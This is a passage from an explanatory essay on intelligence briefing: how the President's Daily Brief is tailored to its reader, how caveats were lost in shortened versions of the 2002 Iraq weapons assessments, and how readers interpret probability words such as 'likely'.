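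The document gave all its readers the same text, but the briefer could adapt it to each of them. If a colleague was likely to call the official about an item, the briefer could supply the facts behind it beforehand. Treverton also points out that a paper written on request usually misses slightly what the official wanted. In a twenty-minute conversation, the analyst can find out what the official really wants to know, and the official can judge how good the analyst is, which matters when the official can't check the analysis. But briefers can't be experts on everything, as Secretary of State Madeleine Albright noted, and much of their work is taking questions to specialists.

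Daily contact carries the risk of growing too close to the officials being briefed. Briefers recalled that officials came to treat them as family, and one who asked where to find coffee ended up at the defense secretary's own pot. The briefers were uneasy when conversation turned to domestic politics. Armitage thought the risk was greatest when the head of an agency did the briefing, because "you bond with your client". A senior CIA officer gave the example of George Tenet, who often attended George W. Bush's briefings as CIA director and told him in 2002 that the evidence of Iraqi weapons was a "slam dunk". But John Negroponte, the first director of national intelligence, saw an advantage in attending, because he could take politically delicate questions that would have put the briefer in a difficult position.

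### The brief in 2025 and 2026

Beth Sanner, who briefed Trump in his first term, described how she did it in *Donald Trump and the President's Daily Brief*, a May 2025 interview with The Cipher Brief. Trump didn't read the document, so Sanner and her predecessor talked to him two or three times a week, for half an hour to an hour. She combined reports from different days and agencies into connected accounts, a practice she called storytelling. She thought these were easier to absorb than six unrelated items. Berger had also found unrelated items to be a weakness of Clinton's brief.

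In his second term, Trump met the briefers much less often. Politico counted 12 sessions from the inauguration to early May 2025. Later that month NBC News counted 14, which is less than one a week, assuming a period of about 18 weeks. International Business Times' *Trump Has Taken Fewer Briefings Than Biden and Obama* reports NBC's comparison with similar periods in earlier terms.

| President and term | Briefings | Average per week |
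|---|---|---|
| Trump, second term | 14 | 0.8 |
| Trump, first term | 55 | 3 |
| Obama | 63 | 3.5 |
| Biden | 90 | 5 |

Lawfare, a national security law site, reports that Trump took 14 briefings in the ten weeks after he resumed them following the 2016 election.

The 2025 count comes from Trump's public schedule, according to Crooked Media's *What A Day*, so it would miss any session the schedule left out. The number of sessions is also a poor measure of how much intelligence a president gets if that president reads the brief. Clinton took almost no briefings, by Sanner's account, but he had the document. For a president who neither reads the brief nor often hears it, fewer sessions probably mean less intelligence. The White House responded that Trump's aides kept him constantly informed. Sanner agreed that an aide would bring him anything urgent, but thought one session a week was too little.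 She also thought that everyone else who meets a president has a reason to please, whereas the briefer's job is to deliver unwelcome facts.

NBC News also reported that officials were considering a video version styled like a Fox News broadcast. The ideas included a network producer and animated graphics. The report relied partly on anonymous sources, and Townhall's *Tulsi Gabbard's Staff Torched NBC News for This Fake News Piece* (2025) records an angry response from the staff of Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence. Obama's tablet already had video, but replacing the meeting with a broadcast would be a bigger change, because a president cannot question a recording and the analysts would not learn what confused him.

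That May, Gabbard moved the assembly of the brief from CIA headquarters to her own office, which she said would make it more timely. Sanner called the move a huge mistake. The editors, graphics staff and technical support were all at the CIA, and briefers based elsewhere would still have to collect their materials and tablets. But Sanner did not think political interference required the move, since an official who wanted to slant the brief could tell the briefer to skip an item, or say afterward that the analysis was poor.

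The administration also cut the number of readers. Lillis, Atwood and Cohen cite five sources for this in *Trump administration has tightly restricted access to president's daily intelligence brief*. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, at first approved each reader herself, and Gabbard later took over. One early proposal would have limited the brief to a handful of very senior officials and roughly ten articles a day. The administration restricted access partly because of leaks from the brief in Trump's first term. Some former officials thought too many people had been receiving it, and expected analysts to write more frankly for a smaller group. Others feared that officials who worked from different information would pursue different policies. Kennedy had this problem in 1961. He questioned his secretaries of state and defense about items they had not seen, and after six months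 he added them to the list.

Jay Clayton became director of national intelligence in August 2026, after Gabbard's resignation and a short period under acting director Bill Pulte. Clayton inherited a 30% staff cut that Pulte had announced, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*. By November Clayton was asking some dismissed employees to come back, according to the NBC News report in Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026). Palmer (2026), in *Secret Chaos Inside Trump’s Spy Agency Exposed*, writes that Clayton also wants to return the office to its traditional work of coordinating the agencies, and that he has scrapped a plan to turn the office of the official who oversees the brief into a private dining room.

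Public reporting on Clayton has covered staff and organization, and it is still unclear how often Trump now takes the briefing. Banco and Landay (2026), in *Exclusive-US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*, report that the director's office still leads the brief and that the CIA says it "participates fully". They also cite two former officials and a current one as saying that some analysts now avoid writing assessments that conflict with the White House's views, for fear of retaliation. The officials would not name the subjects of those assessments. If they are right, analysts may be changing the content of the brief before any editor or briefer sees it.

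### How far tailoring should go

The case for tailoring the brief heavily begins with the fact that nobody can make a president read it. Richard Helms, the CIA director throughout Nixon's first term, was never sure how often Nixon even glanced at it. A president has little time and may ignore the brief altogether if the agency insists on its own format.

Analysts can also adapt a great deal without softening the message. In September 1967 Johnson asked for a separate daily report on North Vietnam. It soon had a section on how Hanoi was presenting American political attitudes to the war, a subject much on his mind. Yet the CIA's analysis that month described a North Vietnamese government that would not change its position. Fifty years later Sanner briefed Trump almost entirely without written text and still told him things he did not want to hear. By her account he was never upset with her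 for it, and she always returned for the next session.

It is hard to tailor the form of a brief to one president without also changing its content. A shorter item may leave out the reasoning the president needs to judge it. A good story suggests that events are connected, which is sometimes false. Choosing subjects by the president's interests leaves gaps in what the brief covers. Briefers who see the president's reactions every morning also learn which items go badly, and may start to leave them out without being told to.

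Intelligence officials who keep raising unwelcome subjects can lose their access or their jobs. John McCone, Kennedy's last CIA director, briefed Johnson in person until they fell out over Vietnam. In 2025 Mike Collins lost his post as head of the National Intelligence Council, apparently because an assessment related to Venezuela did not fit the administration's policy. A brief that leaves out such subjects is worse than no brief, because the president will assume from the omission that all is well.

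Both arguments are right, but about different decisions. A reader may decide when to receive the brief, in what form, and which questions analysts should take up first, but the answers have to come from the evidence, even if they annoy the reader. A reader may also have evidence. When an analyst described a foreign leader's thinking, George W. Bush would sometimes object that he had just talked to the man and heard otherwise. The analyst could weigh that conversation like any other source, allowing for what a foreign leader might want an American president to believe.

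Someone with access to the files could check which kind of tailoring occurred. When a judgment changes after a reader objects, new evidence or a better argument should support the change. Directive 203 already requires analysts to say when a judgment has changed. Different versions of the brief should differ in secret detail, as Obama's did, but reach the same conclusions. The brief should still include bad news that nobody requested, and if a briefer drops an item, the staff should know who asked for that and why.

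Agreeing with the president is weak evidence of flattery by itself, because the president may be right, as Bush was about Nicaragua. But if analysts' errors over many judgments mostly favored the president's policy, that would be strong evidence. Outsiders can see very little of this record while a president is in office. They can sometimes see what happens to people who bring bad news, so Sanner's return for the next session and Collins's dismissal are informative.

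A small readership makes checking harder because fewer people can notice that an item is missing. Even so, George H. W. Bush had his briefers collect every copy, because he expected analysts to hold back if they thought the brief would circulate. But he read it with Scowcroft or Gates, who often disagreed with the items and made the briefer defend them.

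## Putting the conclusion first, and how caveats get lost

An official who scans a paper's topic sentences on the way to a meeting should come away with its main judgment. So analysts put the conclusion first and the support below it, a rule known as bottom line up front (BLUF). The phrase comes from the US Army, whose correspondence rules require writers to open with the main point. ODNI's Directive 203 applies the same rule to intelligence. A paper with several judgments must open with one message drawn from all of them. In a long estimate, the key judgments serve this purpose, and British papers have them too.

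When the conclusion comes first, caveats usually come further down, so a hurried reader misses them and an editor who is short of space cuts them first.

### The parts of a brief

The title of an intelligence report states its judgment. A reader learns something from "Rebels will probably close the airport" and almost nothing from "Security in the capital". But a title has little room to express doubt. The US estimate of October 2002 on Iraq's weapons was titled *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*, and the heading of its chapter on biological weapons included the words "Larger Than Before". A presidential commission remarked in *Case Study*, its chapter on Iraq, that the estimate's title "foretells the conclusion".

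A brief states its conclusion, and what that conclusion means for the reader, in the first sentence or two. The evidence follows, with some indication of how good the sources are. The brief then gives the assumptions the judgment depends on, the alternatives, and why the analyst thinks those alternatives are less likely. It ends with the developments that would change the judgment, which ODNI calls indicators. These let the reader see when the brief is out of date without waiting for the next one.

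### One assessment at three lengths

Suppose that rebels are advancing on the capital of Marovia, an invented country, and a foreign minister must decide when to fly out the families of embassy staff. The flights take four days to arrange. The ambassador would like to wait ten days before starting, so that the children can finish the school term. The analysts write a page:

> Marovian rebels will probably close the capital's airport within three weeks. Embassy families would then have to leave by a road already under shellfire. Satellite pictures show about 4,000 rebels camped 60 kilometers north of the city, though the count could be off by 1,000. The airport has 900 defenders. An officer who defected from the rebels in May says their commanders plan to take the airport first. No other source confirms this, but the rebels began with the airport in the last two cities they captured. We assume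 the army will hold the bridge at Orlo, the only crossing that can carry the rebels' heavy guns. If it doesn't, the rebels could close the airport within two days. The rebels might instead stop outside the city and bargain for a share of power, but we think this is less likely because they refused such an offer in April. An early closure would become more likely if heavy guns moved toward Orlo, and less likely if new talks began.

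An aide cuts the page to a paragraph:

> Marovian rebels will probably close the capital's airport within three weeks, leaving embassy families no way out except a road under shellfire. About 4,000 rebels face 900 defenders, and a defector says the airport is their first target. If the army loses the bridge at Orlo, the airport could close within two days.

Someone else then needs a single sentence for a list of the day's news:

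> Marovian rebels will probably close the capital's airport within three weeks.

| Caveat | Cut at which it goes | Could its loss change the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| The count could be off by 1,000 | Page to paragraph | No. Even 3,000 rebels would far outnumber the defenders |
| Only one source reports the plan | Page to paragraph | Probably not. The rebels' numbers and past behavior point the same way |
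| The rebels might stop and bargain | Page to paragraph | No. "Probably" allows for it, and leaving early would cost the families only the end of a school term |
| Guns moving toward Orlo would be a warning sign | Page to paragraph | Not while the paragraph still mentions the bridge |
| The airport could close within two days if the bridge falls | Paragraph to sentence | Yes |

The aide dropped four caveats without doing harm, but the last cut removed the one that mattered. A minister who sees only the final sentence can agree to the ambassador's plan, because waiting ten days and then taking four to arrange flights still leaves a week. A minister who also knows about the bridge can see that the airport might close in half the time it takes to arrange the flights.

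Adding 11 words would have kept the warning in the sentence: "Marovian rebels will probably close the capital's airport within three weeks, or within two days if the army loses the Orlo bridge." The title on the original page also leaves out the warning, and many readers will see only the title. "Rebels could close the capital's airport at two days' notice" would be safer.

The example suggests that anyone shortening an assessment must keep a caveat if removing it would change what the reader does, including whether they ask a question or put off a decision. Other caveats can be cut, which matters because a brief full of qualifications is hard to use. Under American drafting guidelines from 1994, estimates should be free of "unnecessary hedging".

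To apply the test, an editor has to know what the reader is deciding. The foreign minister doesn't need to know about the error in the rebel count, but an officer planning the airport's defense does. If an aide is going to shorten the paper, the analyst should mark the caveat that has to stay. A document for the public is harder to shorten safely, because its readers are making many different decisions and the editor cannot know them all.

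### Four versions of the 2002 Iraq estimate

In the fall of 2002 the US Congress was debating whether to authorize a war against Iraq. President George W. Bush's administration argued that Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. Several senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, and the heads of the intelligence agencies approved one on October 1. On October 4 the CIA published a white paper on the same subject, partly to meet requests from Congress for an unclassified version. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and found no significant stocks of chemical or biological weapons.

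The estimate reached its readers in four forms: a classified text of about 90 pages, the key judgments at the front of that text, a one-page President's Summary, and a white paper for the public. The white paper was 28 pages long, according to NNBW's *Bush Speech Overstated Iraq Report; al-Qaida Link Wasn't Definite*. Outsiders could not compare the versions before the war, because the government did not release a summary of the classified estimate until July 18, 2003, as the National Security Archive's *What the President Leaked* (2006) records. The most thorough comparison of the classified and public texts is in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004).

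The classified key judgments left out some caveats from the full text. They stated without a caveat that Baghdad "has chemical and biological weapons". A CIA specialist on biological weapons told the Senate committee that this line could have reflected the body of the estimate more accurately and should have included one of the caveats in the text. A CIA specialist on chemical weapons objected to another line, that Iraq had rebuilt its chemical industry mainly to support chemical weapons. Her team thought the weapons program benefited from the rebuilding but was not the reason for it. A State Department analyst said that with more time the key judgments could have better reflected "what was in the back of the book", and pointed out that many readers read only the key judgments.

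The President's Summary was much shorter than the key judgments, but it kept at least one important qualification. Waas (2006) reports in *What Bush Was Told About Iraq* that the one-page October summary included two agencies' doubts that some aluminum tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for a nuclear program. Bush read it with George Tenet, the CIA director, present. In January 2003 Bush received a one-page summary of another estimate, in which the agencies judged that Saddam was unlikely to attack the United States unless his government was about to fall or he wanted revenge for an invasion. Waas relied on records and unnamed officials, and the White House had refused to declassify the summaries. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, had said in 2003 that no doubts about the intelligence behind the October estimate had reached the president.

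If Waas is right, a shorter text can keep its caveats. Someone had written the page for one reader and chosen what that reader had to know. But within a week Bush cited the tubes in a speech in Cincinnati as evidence of a nuclear program and did not mention the disagreement. Best (2006), in *U.S. Intelligence and Policymaking*, suggests that the process for drafting White House speeches may be less sensitive to the complexities of intelligence than the policymaking process.

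The white paper had 28 times as many pages as the President's Summary but left out more of the caveats. The table shows what happened to five of the classified key judgments.

| Subject | Classified key judgments | White paper |
|---|---|---|
| Biological agents | "We judge" that Iraq has some | Iraq has some and could deliver them, "potentially against the U.S. Homeland" |
| Production of chemical agents | "We assess" that it has begun again | It has begun again, "probably" including four named agents |
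| Stock of chemical agents | Probably 100 to 500 metric tons, although "we have little specific information" | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
| A small drone aircraft | Probably for delivering biological agents, though Air Force intelligence disagrees | "Most analysts" think it is probably for delivering biological agents |
| When Iraq might strike the United States | If the regime feared an attack that threatened its survival, or possibly for revenge | Left out |

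The Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) counts five findings that lost the words "we judge" or "we assess" in the white paper. The white paper also left out an admission that the agencies lacked specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's programs. But the CIA removed two alarming claims as well, the upper figure of 500 tons and a judgment that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered biological agents.

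The officials responsible gave the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence a reason for each kind of cut. When work on the white paper began in May, it was not clear which part of the government would publish it, so the national intelligence officer for the region told the drafter to avoid "we" because nobody would know who "we" were. He called the change purely stylistic and thought the heading "key judgments" made it clear that the statements were judgments. Other officials said the council does not mention disagreements between agencies in public papers, because a foreign government could learn from them which cover story would be believed. They left out the passage on when Iraq would use its weapons because the paper was meant to cover only what Iraq possessed, because they had low confidence in the judgment, and because they did not want to show Saddam what they thought of his intentions.

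The stylistic reason is the weakest, because a 1998 white paper on the same subject used "we" only once and still expressed doubt, with phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests". The officials had a better case on secrecy, but if they could not print a caveat, they should also have left out the claim it limited. Instead, someone added the phrase about the US homeland to the public text while the conditions for such an attack stayed secret. The committee found the result inconsistent with the classified estimate.

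Some of these losses matter far more than others by the test from the Marovian example. Many readers could guess that a statement about a secret foreign program was a judgment, but not that the agencies had little specific information on the chemical stockpile. A member of Congress who knew that might have asked for more evidence before voting. The most important loss was the conditions for an Iraqi attack. The agencies thought Saddam was most likely to strike the United States if he believed an invasion was coming, so the war under debate could have brought about the danger it was supposed to prevent. A legislator who read only the white paper, which appeared about a week before the vote, would not have learned this.

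### "Within 45 minutes"

Britain published its own dossier on Iraqi weapons on September 24, 2002, the day Parliament returned early to debate Iraq. Prime Minister Tony Blair had commissioned it three weeks earlier. The Joint Intelligence Committee took responsibility for the text, although it had never produced a public document. The dossier's claim that Iraq could use some of its weapons within 45 minutes of an order became notorious after the invasion. The Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), from an inquiry chaired by Lord Butler, traces how the wording changed.

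The 45-minute figure came from a single intelligence report, in which a source said that Iraqi forces needed 20 minutes on average, and 45 at most, to move chemical and biological munitions into place for an attack. The report did not specify which munitions or where they would be moved from. The staff who drafted assessments thought it meant short-range battlefield munitions going from forward stores to nearby units. If so, the figure was unremarkable, because a well-organized army might be faster.

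The Joint Intelligence Committee's assessment of September 9 put the time at "within 20–45 minutes". It left out the staff's interpretation and the fact that the source had been vague. The dossier gave only the 45-minute figure. One passage in its main text kept the words "intelligence indicates", but another passage and the executive summary stated the claim as fact. Blair repeated the claim in the foreword, where it applied to "some of the WMD".

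On the morning of publication, a BBC reporter described the 45-minute claim and the line about missiles that could reach British bases in Cyprus as made for the tabloids. Some newspapers then took the 45-minute claim to apply to ballistic missiles. Blair later said he had not known until after the war that the report should have been read as referring to battlefield weapons. If so, the caveat had failed to reach him as well as the public.

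The missing caveat easily passes the test because it separated a threat to British bases from a routine fact about Iraqi artillery. The UK Government later defended the assessment by saying that the source had not specified a delivery system, so the text mentioned neither battlefield nor long-range weapons. That is a good reason not to present the staff's guess as a fact, but the drafters could have written that nobody knew which kind of weapon the source meant. Butler's committee prints a version that attributes the claim to a source and adds that the type of weapon, the agents and the context are unclear. This version is 37 words long, compared with 15 for the sentence in the executive summary. The Secret Intelligence Service later doubted one link in the chain that passed on the report.

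The dossier also left out broader warnings. In March 2002 the Joint Intelligence Committee had called the intelligence on Iraq's weapons "sporadic and patchy", and on September 9 it wrote that intelligence "remains limited". The secret papers had these warnings in the body rather than in the key judgments, but ministers and officials were used to reading such papers, and Butler's committee thought they would have taken the warnings into account. The public read in the dossier that the need to protect sources limited the detail it could include, which could suggest that there was stronger evidence behind it. Butler's committee found no sign that anyone had knowingly embellished the intelligence. It concluded that the dossier's judgments went to the outer limits of the evidence but not beyond them, and that leaving out the warnings was a serious weakness.

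Part of the trouble was that the dossier drew on a paper written for a different decision. The analysts had written the September 9 assessment for military planners and had deliberately considered bad cases. A commander has to prepare troops for chemical weapons even if the evidence for them is thin, but the thinness of the evidence matters a great deal to a member of Parliament who is considering whether to go to war. The planning paper also assumed throughout that Iraq would use the weapons only if attacked. The dossier did not repeat this because it dealt with the overall picture, so neither the British nor the American public document linked an Iraqi attack to an invasion.

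Butler's committee preferred that in future the government write such documents itself, have the Joint Intelligence Committee approve the intelligence in them, and publish them without that committee's name. Alternatively, the Joint Intelligence Committee could publish its own assessment with all the usual caveats, but the government would have to accept that this might be less persuasive. The Iraq Inquiry, a later British investigation, agreed that it had been a mistake to combine an assessment with the case for a policy, because the two tasks produce quite different kinds of document.

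The secret assessments changed too. According to testimony in *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, part of that inquiry's report, every one since Butler's review has carried a front-page box on the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence. The key judgments can therefore stay short, and someone who reads only the first page still learns how good the evidence is.

### Whether better summaries would have helped

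Defenders of the two governments can reply that the decision-makers had access to the fuller texts. British ministers had the secret assessments, and senators had themselves asked for the American estimate. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, complained that the Senate's 2004 report never explained why the intelligence committee had not examined the evidence more closely before the war. That is a fair criticism of the committee's members. But the public could not read the secret texts, and putting key judgments first assumes that most officials will not read the rest.

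A more serious reply is that the estimate was wrong, so an accurate summary would have been wrong too. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that most of the major key judgments overstated the underlying intelligence or lacked support in it. The agencies had finished the estimate in about three weeks, instead of the typical three to six months. Several analysts told the committee that more time would have improved the wording, but many of them also said their main conclusions would have stayed the same. The committee agreed that haste had not caused the fundamental flaws. The council had also skipped its usual review by outside experts, but its vice chairman thought they would simply have endorsed the estimate.

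But one of the flaws the committee found was a loss of caveats at an earlier stage than the summary. It called this "layering", which means building a new judgment on older ones without carrying their uncertainty forward. Analysts had treated the presence of a certain tanker truck as a possible sign of activity related to chemical or biological weapons, and they relied largely on this to judge that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002. That judgment became the main basis for the conclusion that Iraq was again producing chemical agents and had stored up to 500 tons of them. A reader of the estimate could not tell how much of this conclusion depended on the truck. The Committee of Privy Counsellors saw a similar risk in Britain, where worst-case estimates could lose their caveats in later papers and become the "prevailing wisdom".

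The test therefore has to apply both when an analyst takes a judgment from an earlier paper and when someone shortens the finished text. Better key judgments could not have made the conclusion about chemical weapons correct, but their caveats could have shown how weak its basis was, and caveats are most useful when a judgment turns out to be wrong.

Even a caveat that an editor keeps in full can mislead readers if it allows for error in only one direction. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence noted that the estimate's statements of uncertainty sometimes suggested that the danger was even greater. One key judgment was that the agencies were seeing "only a portion" of Iraq's efforts because Iraq was so good at hiding them. The agencies did lack information, but an equally possible explanation, that some programs were dormant and there was little to see, did not appear.

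Nobody can show that better documents would have prevented the war. Paul Pillar, a former senior intelligence official whom Best quotes, believed that the administration went to war because it wanted to change the politics of the Middle East, not because of intelligence on Iraqi weapons. If he was right, no wording in the President's Summary would have changed Bush's mind. Better wording might still have influenced Congress and the public, because the administration used intelligence to persuade them.

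Analysts had one more chance to reconsider when United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no evidence of active weapons programs. When the inspectors found no biological weapons work at one suspect site, American analysts attributed this to the inspectors' inexperience and Iraqi deception. Butler's committee was surprised that British officials did not review the quality of their intelligence in early 2003, as inspections kept finding little. If the analysts had written down the previous fall which findings would count against their judgment, they might still have explained the inspections away, but their readers would have had grounds to object.

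## Words for probability and how readers hear them

The word "probably" stayed in the page on Marovia through every cut. But each reader would still have had to decide how likely that meant, and the minister and the ambassador might have chosen different odds. Analysts call such terms "words of estimative probability", after a 1964 essay by Sherman Kent, who had helped found the CIA office that wrote the early National Intelligence Estimates.

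### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies issued an estimate on whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia, a communist country that had broken with Moscow. They concluded that an attack that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked what odds the phrase meant. Kent's own figure was about 65% in favor of an attack. This jolted the chairman, because his staff had taken the phrase to mean considerably lower odds.

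Kent then asked the other members of the Board of National Estimates, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had in mind. One had been thinking of a 20% chance of an attack and another of 80%, with the rest in between. This was the office's 29th estimate in about five months, and Kent wondered whether the board had really agreed on any of the others. The invasion never came, but that doesn't show which member was right, since an event with an 80% chance still fails to happen one time in five.

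Vague wording suits a committee because members who disagree about whether war is likely can still approve the same sentence. Kent thought it also suited individual writers, who could sound definite without taking responsibility for an estimate.

### Kent's scale and the "poets"

Kent and a colleague on the board, the lawyer Maxwell Foster, first listed 11 phrases and gave each one a number. They soon saw that the evidence was too inexact for such fine distinctions, which readers would miss anyway. So they started again from the numbers, with five grades between impossibility and certainty. The ranges in the table follow from the margins Kent gives.

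| Kent's term | Chance | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 2–12% |

The scale has no term for a 15% chance. It is also slightly inconsistent, because the chart puts "probably not" at 30%, but a note to readers puts its synonym "unlikely" at about one chance in four.

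Kent and Foster reserved "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and they banned adjectives in front of it. Kent wrote that any horse in a race can possibly win, even one with three legs. So readers can't learn the odds from "possible" alone, and adding "serious" only seems to give them that information.

A few offices put the chart on the wall, and some enthusiasts wanted it printed inside the back cover of every estimate. Other colleagues laughed at it or never looked at it. Kent called the most determined opponents "poets" and his own side "mathematicians". The poets liked phrases such as "may well" because these hint at odds that the evidence is too thin to support outright. Kent considered that fudging. But he could not answer one of their arguments, that many readers are poets too, who take in only the general drift of a paper and miss the point of a carefully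 chosen "probably".

Fixed wording was also hard to enforce, because someone would have to tell the director of the CIA that a phrase he had just added to the draft was not allowed. Writers needed synonyms too, so Kent accepted "we believe" as another way of saying "probable". Strictly, "we believe it is likely" would then mean 75% of 75%, or about 56%, so Kent ruled that only "likely" should count.

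Kent pointed out a problem that keeping to the chart would make worse. A 30% chance of something dangerous matters a great deal, but a reader told that it is "unlikely" will probably take the danger less seriously than the analyst intended. Kent's only remedy was to use more words.

Kent gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary, and the agencies took decades to adopt one. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) describes an intermediate step in which the National Intelligence Council ranked its terms from least to most likely without giving any numbers.

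### The American and British scales

Directive 203 now attaches percentages to seven grades of likelihood. Britain's scale, which the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) calls the Probability Yardstick, also has seven grades.

| US terms | US range | British term | British range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
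| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

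The American bands for "unlikely" and "likely" each cover 25 percentage points, the band for "roughly even chance" covers 10, and those at the ends cover only four. An analyst who raises their estimate of the chance of a coup from 22% to 43% can therefore keep the word "unlikely", although the estimate has almost doubled. Under the standard on explaining changes of judgment, the analyst should tell readers about the increase, but this works only if the analyst counts it as a change.

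The British bands are narrower, with gaps between them. One gap falls at 50%, so the yardstick has no term for an even chance. The two countries also use different words for the same odds. If analysts in both put the chance of an attack at 42%, the Americans will write "unlikely" and the British will write "realistic possibility". A minister who reads both papers could easily conclude that the allies disagree.

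ODNI strongly encourages analysts to use only one of its two sets of terms. A paper that mixes them must include a note explaining that the paired terms mean the same thing. In Britain, PHIA, the office of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, tells analysts in its standards to explain any probability wording that is not on the yardstick. The UK government says it prefers words to numbers because most intelligence judgments do not come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% could look too precise. It also wants to stop sentences such as "if X happened, Y might follow", which imply a judgment without making one.

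It's hard to know how closely analysts follow the scales. In The Cipher Brief, someone who has written and edited thousands of assessments estimates that a tiny percentage used the directive's framework. The author says analysts write "likely" and "unlikely" all the time without looking up the percentages. This is one person's impression, and the author wants a scale with broader ranges. But if it is even roughly right, a reader who looks up a word in the official table may find a range that the analyst never consulted.

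### Surveys of analysts and officials

The first large survey appeared alongside Kent's essay. David Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports on a questionnaire answered by 240 analysts at the CIA, the State Department and the Defense Intelligence Agency, and by 63 policy officers from the White House, State and the Pentagon. They matched 41 expressions with chances from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. Wark counted a consensus when at least 70% of the answers fell within ten percentage points of the most common one.

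By that test, 16 of the 41 expressions had an agreed meaning. The table shows the most common answer for five expressions and, in brackets, the share of respondents whose answers were within ten points of it.

| Expression | Analysts | Policy officers |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90% (99%) | 90% (94%) |
| Probably | 75% (90%) | 70% (86%) |
| Unlikely | 20% (80%) | 20% (79%) |
| We believe | 70% (55%) | 70% (54%) |
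| Serious possibility | 60% (49%) | 70% (55%) |

Thirteen years after the Yugoslavia estimate, "serious possibility" still meant anything from about 25% to 95%. "We believe", which Kent had accepted as a synonym for "probable", had no agreed meaning either. There was more agreement on the plainer words. Analysts and policy officers both rated 12 of the expressions that had an agreed meaning. The two groups' most common answers were the same for eight of these, and the policy officers' answer was five or ten points lower for the other four. These answers give little support to Wark's statement that policy officers consistently gave lower figures than analysts.

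Wark's standard for consensus was generous, since it allowed a range 20 percentage points wide and up to three in ten respondents could still disagree. The survey was informal, and Wark could not rule out that colleagues had compared answers.

In a smaller test at NATO, intelligence analysts gave 23 officers, all used to reading intelligence, a set of sentences about a Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that differed only in the probability phrase. The officers assigned similar probabilities to "better than even", but their answers for most other phrases varied greatly. They knew Kent's scale, but their answers showed that they were not using it.

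### Why a published scale does not fix the meaning

Ho, Budescu and colleagues, including the psychologists Mandeep Dhami and David Mandel, studied whether official scales match what analysts mean. They asked 34 Canadian intelligence analysts to rate how well each probability from 0 to 100%, in steps of ten, could replace a given phrase. The ratings show which number fits a phrase best for each analyst and how quickly the fit declines above and below that number. Twenty-seven British analysts did a similar task.

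On average, the Canadians chose 23% as the number that best fitted "remote chance", and the British chose 17%. The American scale allows at most 5%. Answers varied very widely, and a minority who gave the phrase a high number probably pulled the averages up. For "almost certainly", the Canadians averaged 84% and the British 89%, both below the official 95%.

The researchers used the Canadian ratings to build a new scale, in which each phrase covered the range where it fitted better than its neighbors. The British analysts' readings fell inside the new ranges 79% of the time, compared with 53% for the American scale and 56% for the scale that Britain's Defence Intelligence then used. For most phrases, their readings were closer to the American scale than to the British one. That British scale, which is no longer used, defined "realistic possibility" as anything from 25% to 50%, so anyone who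 applies today's yardstick to an old paper will misread the phrase.

A scale can do better in this kind of comparison by having wider bands, because more answers fall inside them, but wider bands also give the reader less information. The new scale's advantage over the American one was largest at the extremes, where the American bands are very narrow. But leaders sometimes need to distinguish a 2% chance of a nuclear accident from a 15% chance, and they can't if "remote" covers both. An organization has to choose between words that match ordinary usage and words that separate rare events from merely unlikely ones.

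Readers also rarely look up the definitions of probability words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate research, publishes its own table of these words, in which "very likely" means more than 90%. In an international survey that Ho and colleagues reanalyzed, people read sentences from the panel's reports with the table available. Only 27% of British and 25% of Australian best estimates fell inside the panel's ranges. When Budescu and colleagues put the table behind a link in another survey, people opened it about one time in eight.

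These misreadings can build up because analysts rely on each other's papers. Dhami (2018) warns that errors can compound when one agency uses another's reporting. If an analyst writes "unlikely" for a 40% chance and a colleague at another agency takes it as 20%, the colleague's next paper may start from the wrong figure without any sign of the error in the text.

### Four ways to show the scale

*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a better layout would help. Its participants, 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian, read eight sentences from US intelligence reports, including a warning that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. Each sentence contained "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". After each one, participants gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability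 the report's writers had meant.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. The first saw only the words. The second could click a link to the table from Directive 203, and the third could hover over the phrase to see its range. The fourth saw the range in brackets in the sentence itself, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

The main measure was how much a participant's range overlapped with the official one. Suppose someone takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15%. The official range is 5 to 20%, so the two share ten points (5 to 15) out of the 19 they cover together (1 to 20), an overlap of 53%.

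| Format | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Range on mouse-over | 40% | 65% |
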